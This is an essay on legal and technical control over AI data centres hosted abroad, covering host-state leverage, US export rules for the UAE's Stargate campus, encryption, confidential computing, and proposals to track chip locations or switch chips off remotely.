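Many investors expect hosts to keep their promises because the hosts have too much to lose. A host that seized a data centre would deter future investors. It would also struggle to run the centre, since the chips need spare parts and software updates from abroad. The Gulf's AI deals with Washington tie the region more closely to American hardware and software, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. Many other hosts also rely on American operators, as Richardson and colleagues found.

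This is a good argument against the risk that a host will seize a cluster to use it, but a weaker one against the risk of threats. A host that wants a concession in a trade dispute needs only to make the cluster's owner believe that it might cut the power, which does not require running the cluster. Quinn Emanuel point out that the host gains bargaining power once the investor has spent its money on something it cannot move. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that hosts could gain similar leverage over the United States if much of the US AI industry came to depend on foreign sites. Dependence may already be mutual, since CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes the Gulf states as increasingly indispensable to the expansion of AI because of their cheap energy.

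No state appears to have seized a large foreign-owned AI data centre, but few existed until recently, so older infrastructure is a better test. Spain had attracted an estimated €13 billion of foreign money into renewable energy before it cut the returns. Italy reduced the guaranteed prices for existing solar plants by 17 to 25 per cent, although the operators had individual twenty-year contracts. Both are rich democracies that depend on foreign investment, and neither seized any plants. Concern for their reputation seems to deter governments from openly seizing assets much more than from changing the terms.

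Djibouti seized a container terminal even though its economy depends on foreign shipping. It could turn to another partner, the Chinese ports company China Merchants, and container cranes do not need an American export licence. The closest equivalent in AI would be a host that could replace American chips and engineers with Chinese ones. As long as few hosts can do that at scale, outright seizure is unlikely, but operators have good reason to worry about permits, electricity prices and grid connections.

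### What the host has a right to know

The host state needs most of these powers to govern, though investors' lawyers tend to describe them all as risks. A data centre has high-voltage equipment, batteries and tanks of diesel, and the local fire brigade has to deal with any accident. The technicians and cleaners are entitled to safe conditions and their wages. Neighbours have to live with the noise, the generator exhaust and the demand for water. A stabilisation clause that froze labour and environmental law for 50 years would deny these people protections that everyone else in the country received. Such clauses should at least allow rules that apply equally to local companies.

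The host also has to deal with crime. Someone may use rented servers to run a fraud or store images of child abuse, and the victims may be the host's own citizens. The host may also owe a duty to other states. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. If a customer launched cyberattacks from a protected hall, the victim would complain to the host first.

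According to the law firm Freshfields, governments that screen foreign investment increasingly consider who can access a data centre's data and how far essential services would come to depend on a foreign owner, as well as who owns the centre.

A treaty can meet many of these needs without giving the host access to the servers. Fire and labour inspectors could enter with an escort and stay away from the disks. The guest state could promise to preserve evidence of serious crimes and answer requests for it within a fixed time. It could also declare what kinds of work the site does and tell the host when that changes.

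The host would find it hard to check such a declaration. A meter at the substation shows how much electricity a hall uses, but not whether the machines are training a weather model or a military one. The two governments could appoint an auditor they both trust, with access to the operator's records and a duty to report only whether the declaration is true. A guest state with a secret military project would probably refuse the audit, and the host would then have a good reason not to offer inviolability.

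## What control does the country that supplied the chips keep?

A host state that seized an AI cluster would need US permission to replace most of the chips, and US export rules would still apply to the chips already there. These rules give the US government some control over data centres where it owns nothing and has no police.

The United States mainly keeps control over supply. It can stop a data centre from getting more chips, and it can punish companies that break the conditions on the chips they already have. But export law doesn't let American officials enter the building, read the files or switch off the machines. To do any of those things, they need the host state's consent or the operator's cooperation.

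### How the rules follow a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers most American export controls. Its rules cover American goods wherever they are. They also cover many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, including Nvidia chips that a Taiwanese factory ships straight to the Gulf.

Three kinds of transaction can require a US export licence. An export sends goods out of the United States, a *re-export* sends them from one foreign country to another, and an *in-country transfer* changes who uses them, or for what purpose, within one foreign country. A data centre in Abu Dhabi may therefore need American permission to sell its chips to a company in Kenya or to another company in Abu Dhabi. It may also need a new licence if a chip stays where it is but its user or purpose changes.

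The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to an export licence, as it did in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China. Under that rule, BIS expects the buyer to screen its customers and block unauthorised remote access. An outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States to confirm that the chips match the application. The applicant must also list any remote users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Iran, Russia or five other places.

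The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs consent to inspect a data centre abroad. It has an export control officer in the United Arab Emirates, but that officer has no police powers there and can't force a data centre to allow an inspection. If a company or its government refuses, BIS can restrict the company's access to American goods. BIS can also ask for consent in advance. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended an older approval programme to foreign data centres so that approved sites could get chips faster. Companies in that programme have to let US officials review their sites.

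Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation of US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, which would be $2 billion for a $1 billion shipment of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also bar a company from receiving American goods. An Emirati company with no assets in the United States might ignore the fine, but a ban would still cut off its supply of new chips and spare parts.

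The regulations also forbid anyone to use or service an item if they know a violation has occurred in connection with it. An operator that learned its chips had reached it illegally would therefore have to stop running them. This is the closest export law comes to letting the supplying country shut the chips down, and it works only if the operator obeys.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a joint AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. It would be the largest such site outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Abu Dhabi company G42 leads the project's consortium, which includes American partners.

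The first large project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), an announcement on the Emirati president's website. Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco supplies the network and its security, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is a partner. The plan was for a campus of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) with nuclear, solar and gas power. Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the plan has since changed to a network of smaller, hardened sites because of Iranian threats.

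The announcement does not name the landowner. Developers in the Gulf seldom own their land, so the site probably belongs to the emirate or a body it controls. Whoever owns it, the UAE is the host state, and its police and courts have their ordinary powers there unless an unpublished agreement limits them. The United States is the home state of the two operators.

The chips have arrived slowly. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rest of the rack, 35,000 chips would draw some 70 megawatts. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that the first batch had reached the UAE.

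In December 2026 Khazna, G42's data-centre company, announced that it had finished the campus's first two buildings, which will have a combined capacity of 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the planned total. They are now entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, so the campus doesn't seem to have any capacity in regular service yet. The UAE Embassy promised 500 megawatts in 2026 in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which now looks out of reach.

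### The Regulated Technology Environment

The United States and the UAE address worries about chip theft and smuggling mainly through security rules called the *Regulated Technology Environment*. Emirati organisations that buy controlled American technology must follow physical and cybersecurity protocols, with regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. Al Otaiba described the rules in UAE Preferred's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Celebrates UAE-US AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) and argued that the direct involvement of American companies would also protect the chips.

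The governments do not appear to have published the protocols, so it is unclear whether an American auditor could arrive unannounced or what would happen if the site failed an audit. An operator given a month's notice could hide violations before the auditor arrived.

G42 is also testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. According to the UAE Embassy, the system uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and shows American officials in real time whether only authorised customers are using the cluster. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state, welcomed the system but called it "a voluntary framework". G42 could presumably stop sharing the information, though that would be unwise while its chip supply depends on Washington's approval. A foreign government that hosts data under G42's Digital Embassies framework should ask whether American officials would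 see its workloads too.

The UAE already lets US customs officers at Abu Dhabi's airport inspect travellers before they fly to the United States, and the embassy cites this as evidence of trust. A similar agreement could station American inspectors at the campus, with defined rights to enter and examine the racks. No such agreement seems to be public.

When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a contract that bound them to standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The US and UAE governments helped to shape this contract, which the companies called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The Biden administration supported the partnership after tightening chip controls the year before, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

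### What Washington relaxed in July 2026

American export rules sort countries into groups. Until July 2026 the UAE was in two groups that face trade restrictions, one over missiles and the other over chemical and biological weapons. On 10 July BIS took it out of both and added it to Country Group A:5, which gets the most favourable treatment.

According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), the rule mostly widens access to *licence exceptions*, which are standing permissions that replace individual licences if the exporter meets set conditions. News reports had wrongly described the change as making chips and military goods licence-free for the UAE. Advanced AI chips have a separate regime, which depends on who receives them. The list is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

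| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Does not cover state-owned companies or contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | Ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | No end date |
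| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | Yes | BIS intends to treat applications favourably |
| Other companies | Yes | May ask to join the list |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. OpenAI, Oracle and G42 can therefore equip Stargate UAE without a licence for each shipment, but G42 would need one to sell the chips to an Emirati bank. The entries for American companies cover their subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. Core42 has its own entry. Khazna is on neither list, so it might need a licence to receive chips in its own name.

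A place on the list does not override the separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users, such as weapons programmes and blacklisted companies, and exporters must still keep records for five years. BIS made the change without consulting the public, because export-control rules are exempt from the usual requirement to do so, and a later administration could reverse it just as quickly.

Because of the exemption for government agencies, the UAE might not break the licensing rules if it requisitioned OpenAI's chips for its own ministries, since the chips would pass from one approved user to another. The transfer could still break the rules if BIS had first removed the government from the list or if the chips were going to a forbidden use.

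The expiry date for G42 may matter more than the exemption itself. BIS expects G42 and Core42 to become American companies by 6 April 2027; otherwise they will have to apply to stay on the list. It is unclear what "become U.S. companies" requires. If G42 were incorporated in the United States, an American court could order it to hand over data it controls in Abu Dhabi. That would give the US government more direct access to the data than a licence condition does. It would also make G42 less attractive to governments that want to avoid American orders.

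### Was it a good bargain?

The United States justifies the change largely by its alliance with the UAE. In the July notice, BIS cites the two countries' cooperation against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's own export-control system. It also says the UAE played "a key role" in a recent American military operation. Al Otaiba argues that the UAE is committed to American technology, saying "We are not hedging." The Emirati side also presents the audits and the monitoring system as evidence that it can protect the chips.

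*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Just Security, 2026) argues that Washington gave away too much by letting G42 buy millions of chips without the security conditions that applied to earlier shipments. The UAE seems to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The article also predicts that other states, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, will ask for the same treatment.

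The most convincing argument for licensing each shipment is that it preserves bargaining power. A government can ask for something with each licence, such as another audit or a change to the customer list. It can also withdraw a buyer's general approval, but that is a much more drastic step against an ally. BIS kept some of this power by making G42's approval temporary, and it could demand better security before the April deadline, but the American companies have no such deadline.

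Leber and colleagues refer to "state-backed Emirati companies like G42", which makes the relaxation sound broader than it is. The July list exempts only two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. MGX, which is also state-backed, still needs licences. The critics acknowledge that the war in the region and a shortage of skilled staff may keep the UAE from fully using its new access.

They are also concerned that American officials now have less visibility and less legal authority to protect model weights from theft. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for the weights of certain advanced models, as part of a wider rule that BIS never enforced. BIS formally abolished the classification in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. OpenAI therefore needs no licence under that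 classification to copy a model to Abu Dhabi. The company has strong commercial reasons to guard its weights, but its idea of adequate security may differ from the government's.

The critics also warned in August that the July change removed limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres, because those limits were licence conditions. The warning was reasonable at the time, but BIS restored much of the protection three months later.

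### The November rule on remote customers

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing time from a data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf and training its model over the network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May that they already needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, even outside China. It was much less clear whether renting computing time to those companies also required a licence.

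Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since 19 November. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The location of the data centre doesn't matter. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency explains that it wants to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

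The threshold is 12 million in *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. That is small compared with the tens of thousands of newer chips the United States has approved for the Gulf.

Suppose a Chinese AI laboratory rents 600 H100s in Abu Dhabi, which keeps the operator below the licensing threshold. If the laboratory also rents 300 at a second site, and the two sites share workloads as one system, the operator must count all the chips together. The total of 900 exceeds the threshold, so the operator needs a licence. Splitting a large order among linked sites therefore does not avoid the requirement. An operator with several unrelated Chinese customers must also add up what it provides to them.

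The rule also applies if the customer changes after the chips have arrived. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and signs up the Chinese laboratory a year later, its owner or operator must get a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case.

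A supplier cannot easily plead ignorance, because American export rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. The ownership rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai, but normally not a Singapore-based company without a Chinese parent, even if Chinese engineers founded it. This gives some customers a reason to rearrange their ownership.

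The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as software that picks videos or products for users. BIS does not consider these systems the same threat to national security, although the hardware that runs them may also be able to train a general model. Operators would have to monitor what a customer does with the machines, which may be difficult if the customer keeps its work confidential.

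A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because BIS considers buyers there more likely to pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The UAE is not one of the five countries, so its July exemptions stand.

But those exemptions do not cover the remote-access rule, because the July list expressly leaves that part of the regulations in force. G42, OpenAI and Oracle therefore all need a licence before they provide a Chinese company with remote access above the threshold. This addresses much of the criticism about Chinese access, but it does less for security inside the building because the rule does not regulate who guards the machines.

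BIS also warns that host states tolerating evasion could face American import restrictions, new licence requirements or a move to a less favourable country group. Losing its place in A:5 would be a serious penalty for the UAE, so its government now has its own reason to check who rents chips from G42.

The rule may still change. It is an *interim final rule*, which means it already applies while BIS takes comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expect debate about the threshold and how to count linked sites. They also call some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable", so operators with past Chinese customers may face a dispute over whether they broke the old rules.

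### Can Washington regulate a foreign company because of its chips?

The United States bases these controls on the American technology in the chips and on its own national security. This legal basis is unusual because it can cover a deal in which the seller, the buyer and the building are all foreign, such as G42 selling computing time in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese company.

Other governments have rejected this reasoning. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. European governments protested that this violated international law, and Britain ordered several companies to carry out their contracts. The United States lifted the controls within months.

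The UAE could likewise order G42 to serve a Chinese customer. It has little reason to try, because it depends on American suppliers far more than the European companies did. American chip controls work mostly because of this dependence, so they would weaken if the Gulf could buy comparable chips elsewhere.

### Who could switch the machines off?

| What Washington might want | Does export law provide it? | What else it would need |
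|---|---|---|
| Stop new chips and parts | Yes | Suppliers that obey |
| Punish a violation | Yes | People or assets within reach |
| Inspect the racks | Only by agreement | Consent of the UAE and the operator |
| Read a customer's files | No | A disclosure order to a company that controls them |
| Switch off the machines | No | An operator that obeys |

Suppose BIS learns that a Chinese military laboratory is using 5,000 chips in Abu Dhabi through a front company. If Oracle runs the cluster, it would almost certainly close the account once BIS told it about the violation, because its managers and most of its business are in the United States. Its engineers could do so remotely, without any American official having to enter the building.

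If G42 runs the cluster, BIS can take G42 off the approved list and ask the Emirati government to intervene. Nvidia would stop deliveries and support. But if both G42 and the UAE refused to cooperate, these measures would not stop the chips already in Abu Dhabi, which would keep working until enough of them failed. That could take years, long enough to train several models. The threat of losing future chips may well be enough to prevent such a refusal, since AI companies always want the next generation.

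Technical monitoring alone wouldn't stop unauthorised use. G42's system could reveal an unauthorised customer, and location checks built into the chips could show whether someone had moved them, but somebody in control of the cluster would still have to end the customer's access.

This makes the operator's nationality at least as important as the origin of the chips. Because OpenAI and Oracle operate Stargate UAE, the United States has considerable influence over it even without licences. The UAE's influence comes from the site itself, which G42 builds and Emirati police can enter. Either government could probably stop the cluster without the other's consent, the UAE by cutting the power and the United States through the operators, but neither could easily keep it running alone.

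### American data embassies in Saudi Arabia

Another proposal is for the United States to become a guest state under Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law and use the hubs to control computing power there. American authority would then depend on Saudi consent as well as on the origin of the chips.

A Private Hub would suit the US government's own systems, while an Extended Hub, which a company runs under a guest state's guarantee, would suit commercial AI better. The agreement between the two governments could let American inspectors examine the racks, require the operator to identify its customers and let American officials order a shutdown. The draft law does not grant these powers automatically, so the agreement would have to include them.

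This arrangement would give the United States more control than export law does, especially over a site that has already received its chips. But Saudi Arabia could still end the arrangement on national security grounds or cut the site's power. As guarantor, the United States would also be answerable to Saudi Arabia if the American company misbehaved.

The arrangement would not cover data centres outside the hub. Humain can buy American chips for its own sites, and Saudi Arabia would probably resist putting those sites under American law. The United States might therefore end up with close control over American companies, which it can already regulate, and much less over Humain.

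The United States could require a hub agreement before easing a country's access to chips. Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia to seek the treatment that the UAE received in July. Saudi Arabia would have the most reason to accept American inspectors while it was waiting for the US decision.

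## Can encryption keep out a court or a landlord?

The operator can often read a customer's files, and so can police who carry off the disks, though export law does not let the supplier's government do so. Customers can protect their data by setting up encryption themselves, without a treaty or statute. Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without a secret number, called the key. How well it works depends on what the machines are doing with the data.

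### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption protects data well both *at rest* (stored on a disk) and *in transit* (moving over a network), because disks can store data and networks can carry it without decrypting it. A ministry can encrypt a backup at home and store it abroad for years without ever decrypting it there.

Data *in use* is harder to protect because a processor normally needs it in readable form. To run an AI model, a chip multiplies the model's weights by numbers that represent the user's request. Anyone who can read the machine's memory at that moment can copy the weights. *Homomorphic encryption*, a way of calculating on encrypted data, would avoid this, but it is still far too slow for large models.

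### Who holds the key?

Suppose again that a Delaware company runs a data hall in a Gulf state and stores the Polish finance ministry's tax register there. The ministry generates a master key in Warsaw inside a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The ministry encrypts each file with a separate data key, then encrypts the data keys with the master key. The hall stores the encrypted files and the encrypted data keys, and neither can be decrypted without the master key.

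When a program in the hall needs a file, it sends the encrypted data key to Warsaw. The ministry's system checks the request, decrypts the data key and returns it over a secure connection. The program opens the file and deletes the data key when it has finished. If the ministry stops answering, programs in the hall cannot open any more files once they have deleted the data keys they already hold.

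Cloud companies sell several encryption key options under similar names. A customer that "brings its own key" often uploads it to the operator's key service, and a court can then order the operator to decrypt the data with that key.

| Arrangement | Where the master key is | What the operator can hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's key | With the operator | Readable files |
| Customer's key, uploaded | With the operator | Readable files |
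| Customer's key, kept outside the cloud | With the customer | Encrypted files, plus whatever is readable while a program is using it |
| Customer encrypts before sending | With the customer | Encrypted files, account details and connection records |

An American judge cannot make the Delaware company produce a key it has never held. But if the company's software processes the register, a court or intelligence agency could, where the law allows, try to make the company save a readable copy the next time someone opens a file.

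A ministry that keeps its own keys risks losing its data if it loses its only master key. A state that stores a backup abroad in case of invasion should not keep the only key at home. It could split the key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it, and keep some of them in its embassies. Diplomatic law already protects those buildings, so this needs no new treaty.

### Confidential computing

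*Confidential computing* uses hardware features meant to protect data during processing, even from the operator. The processor sets aside an isolated environment and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The operator's software can start or stop this environment but cannot read its contents. Recent Nvidia AI chips have a similar mode, and the main processor and the AI chip encrypt the data they exchange.

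The customer still needs to know that the environment is genuine before it sends anything secret. It relies on *attestation*, a signed report of what hardware and software is running. For an AI model, the process works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, uploads them and keeps the key on its own server.
2. The hall starts an isolated environment. The chips record a digital fingerprint of the software they load and sign a report with a key that the manufacturer built in.
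3. The developer's server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the version it has approved.
4. If both match, the server sends the key over a connection that ends inside the environment, where the software decrypts the weights.

The operator is then running a model that it cannot copy by ordinary means, and a court order addressed to it would produce only encrypted files. The developer must still check its own software carefully. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the version made by the American chipmaker AMD, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct, so a program with a flaw that leaks data would still pass the check.

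The customer must also trust the manufacturer. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so a government that uses confidential computing to keep out American courts still depends on American companies for the chips, their internal software and the certificates.

### What it costs in speed

Confidential computing used to be too slow or too limited for large models, but in recent tests it slowed them only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss of throughput when Nvidia's H100 ran language models. The loss shrank as the chip handled longer requests or more of them at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the later H200 and explains that data entering or leaving the protected area needs extra copying. The slowdown therefore comes mostly from moving data, not from the calculations. Replacing one model with another also takes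 longer in confidential mode, according to earlier work cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests the newer B200 by running the same work on one machine with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost 1 to 3 per cent of its throughput, but standard software lost 30 to 40 per cent because of settings that an engineer could change. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from good results, though the 30 to 40 per cent loss is unfavourable.

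If those results held for 35,000 chips, the number Washington authorised G42 to buy in 2025, good settings would reduce computing capacity by the equivalent of 350 to 1,050 chips, and poor ones by 10,500 to 14,000. But a test on one machine is weak evidence about a large training run, in which thousands of machines constantly exchange data.

### The trouble with physical access

The designers of confidential computing mainly wanted to protect customers from hackers and from a cloud company's administrators. They assumed that whoever controls the building would not tamper with the chips. The AMD primer states explicitly that the customer trusts the cloud company with the hardware but not with the software.

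In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected environments if the attacker can attach a device to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current processors encrypt their memory, which manufacturers can correct only by changing the hardware. If the stolen secrets include a key that signs attestation reports, an attacker could make a compromised machine appear secure.

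Nobody can carry out these attacks over a network, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that tightly guarded data centres resist them better. That should reassure a customer worried about strangers, but much less so one worried about the host state, whose police can order the guards to open the door. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against the party with the best physical access, and a guest state that fears its host still needs a promise of inviolability.

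The bigger threat to data in use is probably a secret visit, in which someone adds hardware or software to a server and then puts it back into service. A sudden raid is less dangerous because ordinary memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so police who unplug the servers and take them away will mostly have encrypted disks. They could keep the disks for years in the hope of obtaining the key or finding a flaw in the encryption.

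### Guards, sensors and erased keys

Physical security is meant to make it hard for anyone to enter unnoticed. The guest state can put its machines in a separate room or locked cage, with its own cameras sending footage home. Sensors can report an open door or server case. Some hardware security modules erase their keys if somebody tries to open them.

Staffing matters as much as physical locks. The guest state can ask for background checks and require two people, one of them its own employee, to be present whenever anyone touches a machine. A local technician who does not hold the encryption keys cannot reveal them under pressure, but the police could still make the technician let someone in. The guest state would at least hear about it from its own employee.

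If an intruder gets in, erasing the keys is much faster than erasing the data. Overwriting a 20-terabyte hard disk takes about a day. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, and destroying every copy of it makes the whole disk unreadable. The guest state can destroy the keys from abroad if they are on its own server or in a module it controls remotely.

A local employee who erases keys after hearing about a search warrant may be guilty of destroying evidence. A safer design keeps no lasting keys in the hall and locks the machines automatically whenever they lose contact with the guest state. But then a cut cable also stops the service, so a state that wants its registers to keep running in a crisis has to accept somewhat weaker protection.

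### Can a chip report where it is?

The supplier's government is concerned instead with whether the chips are still where the licence says they should be. One proposed check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, nearly 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, would need at least about 60 milliseconds to answer a server there. The chip signs its answer with a built-in key so that a nearby computer cannot answer for it.

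A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a late reply does not prove smuggling. The check also does not identify who is using the chip, so the result would be the same if a Chinese customer were renting time on a machine in Abu Dhabi.

Nvidia offers monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, which is free for users of its recent data-centre chips, according to Converge Digest. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from its response times, starting with the Blackwell generation. This helps a company show that it is obeying its licence, but the operator chooses whether to install the software, and a smuggler would not.

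As of early December 2026, American law does not require location checks on chips, but that may change soon. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would add requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it within days. Some of the language comes from the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions amid* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

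In June, Representative Huizenga (2026) proposed an earlier version of that act, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips abroad. The mechanism could be a response-time check, an on-site audit or regular confirmation from an American company that controls the chips. Oracle could perhaps satisfy the rule at Stargate UAE by certifying that every chip was still there. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and would have to work out how to apply the rule in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws.

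The Semiconductor Industry Association called the checks "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

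### Could someone switch the chips off remotely?

A chip with remote disabling might need a new signed permission every month and stop working without one. No AI chip on the market is known to have remote disabling. Converge Digest reports that Nvidia says its monitoring software contains no kill switch or backdoor and cannot change a chip's settings. In the chipmaking equipment industry, though, the Dutch company ASML can reportedly shut down its most advanced machines remotely.

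Huizenga's version would not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches or *geofencing*, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area, but it would not forbid the department to require them under its other powers. The department would also have to study ways to prevent unauthorised use and could add stronger mechanisms later. A Gulf government could reasonably conclude that the chips it buys today have no kill switch but that a later generation might.

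Such a switch would let Washington shut down a cluster that already has its chips without the operator's help, which it needs at present. A hacker who found the way in could do the same. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any.

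Nvidia may already have a weaker off switch for customers who use confidential computing. If their key servers rely on Nvidia's attestation service and Nvidia stops vouching for a cluster, the servers will not release the keys. A customer can run its own checks, but it still needs Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

### Orders to decrypt

The simplest legal way for a government to get past encryption is to order somebody to unlock the data. British law lets the authorities demand a key or the readable data, and anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or five in national security and child-indecency cases. In India, which may become a host state, the maximum is seven years.

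An order to decrypt data is useful only against someone who can comply. A Gulf court could order the Delaware company's local manager to decrypt the Polish register, but the manager could truthfully answer that the key was in Warsaw, beyond the court's reach. A private customer is more exposed. If a Polish bank has an office in the host state, the court can pressure its staff there until headquarters releases the key. In the United States, judges disagree about whether the constitutional right against self-incrimination protects a person from giving up a passcode, but a company has no such right.

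### Orders to change the service

A government can order a company to design its service so that the company can comply with demands for data. In Britain, section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the home secretary to do this through a *technical capability notice*, which can apply to companies and conduct outside the country.

The British government served Apple with a secret notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an option for iCloud storage that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read the files even under a valid order. Apple withdrew the option for British users in February 2025 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). In August the American intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but the *Financial Times* reported in October that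 Britain had issued a new order.

The British government refused to confirm any of this until 19 November 2026, when a tribunal ruled in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that it could no longer keep the notice's existence secret. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and a hearing on that is due in the first half of 2027.

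The government argues that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home or car and that "the online world is no different". It says its notice only requires Apple to keep an ability to help that the company has long had. Security engineers usually reply that a company cannot build a way in for the police without also creating one that others may find. Australia's law partly reflects this point by forbidding notices that would create a "systemic weakness".

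The Apple case shows that an operator may stop offering customer-held keys even if those keys can withstand a disclosure order. A host state with a similar law could tell a cloud company with a data centre there to withdraw them, and the customer might not learn why. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

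With attestation, if an operator secretly changes the software inside a protected environment, the software's fingerprint changes too, and the customer's server should refuse to release the key. This protects the customer only if they check each update before approving it. A guest state that runs its own machines and writes its own software is safer still, because the host state has no cloud company it can compel.

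### Rules on importing and using encryption

The host state can also restrict the encryption itself. China, for example, requires import licences for certain commercial encryption products. In August 2010 the UAE announced it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web services because it could not monitor their encrypted traffic. It dropped the plan days before the October deadline, saying the services now met its rules but not explaining what had changed.

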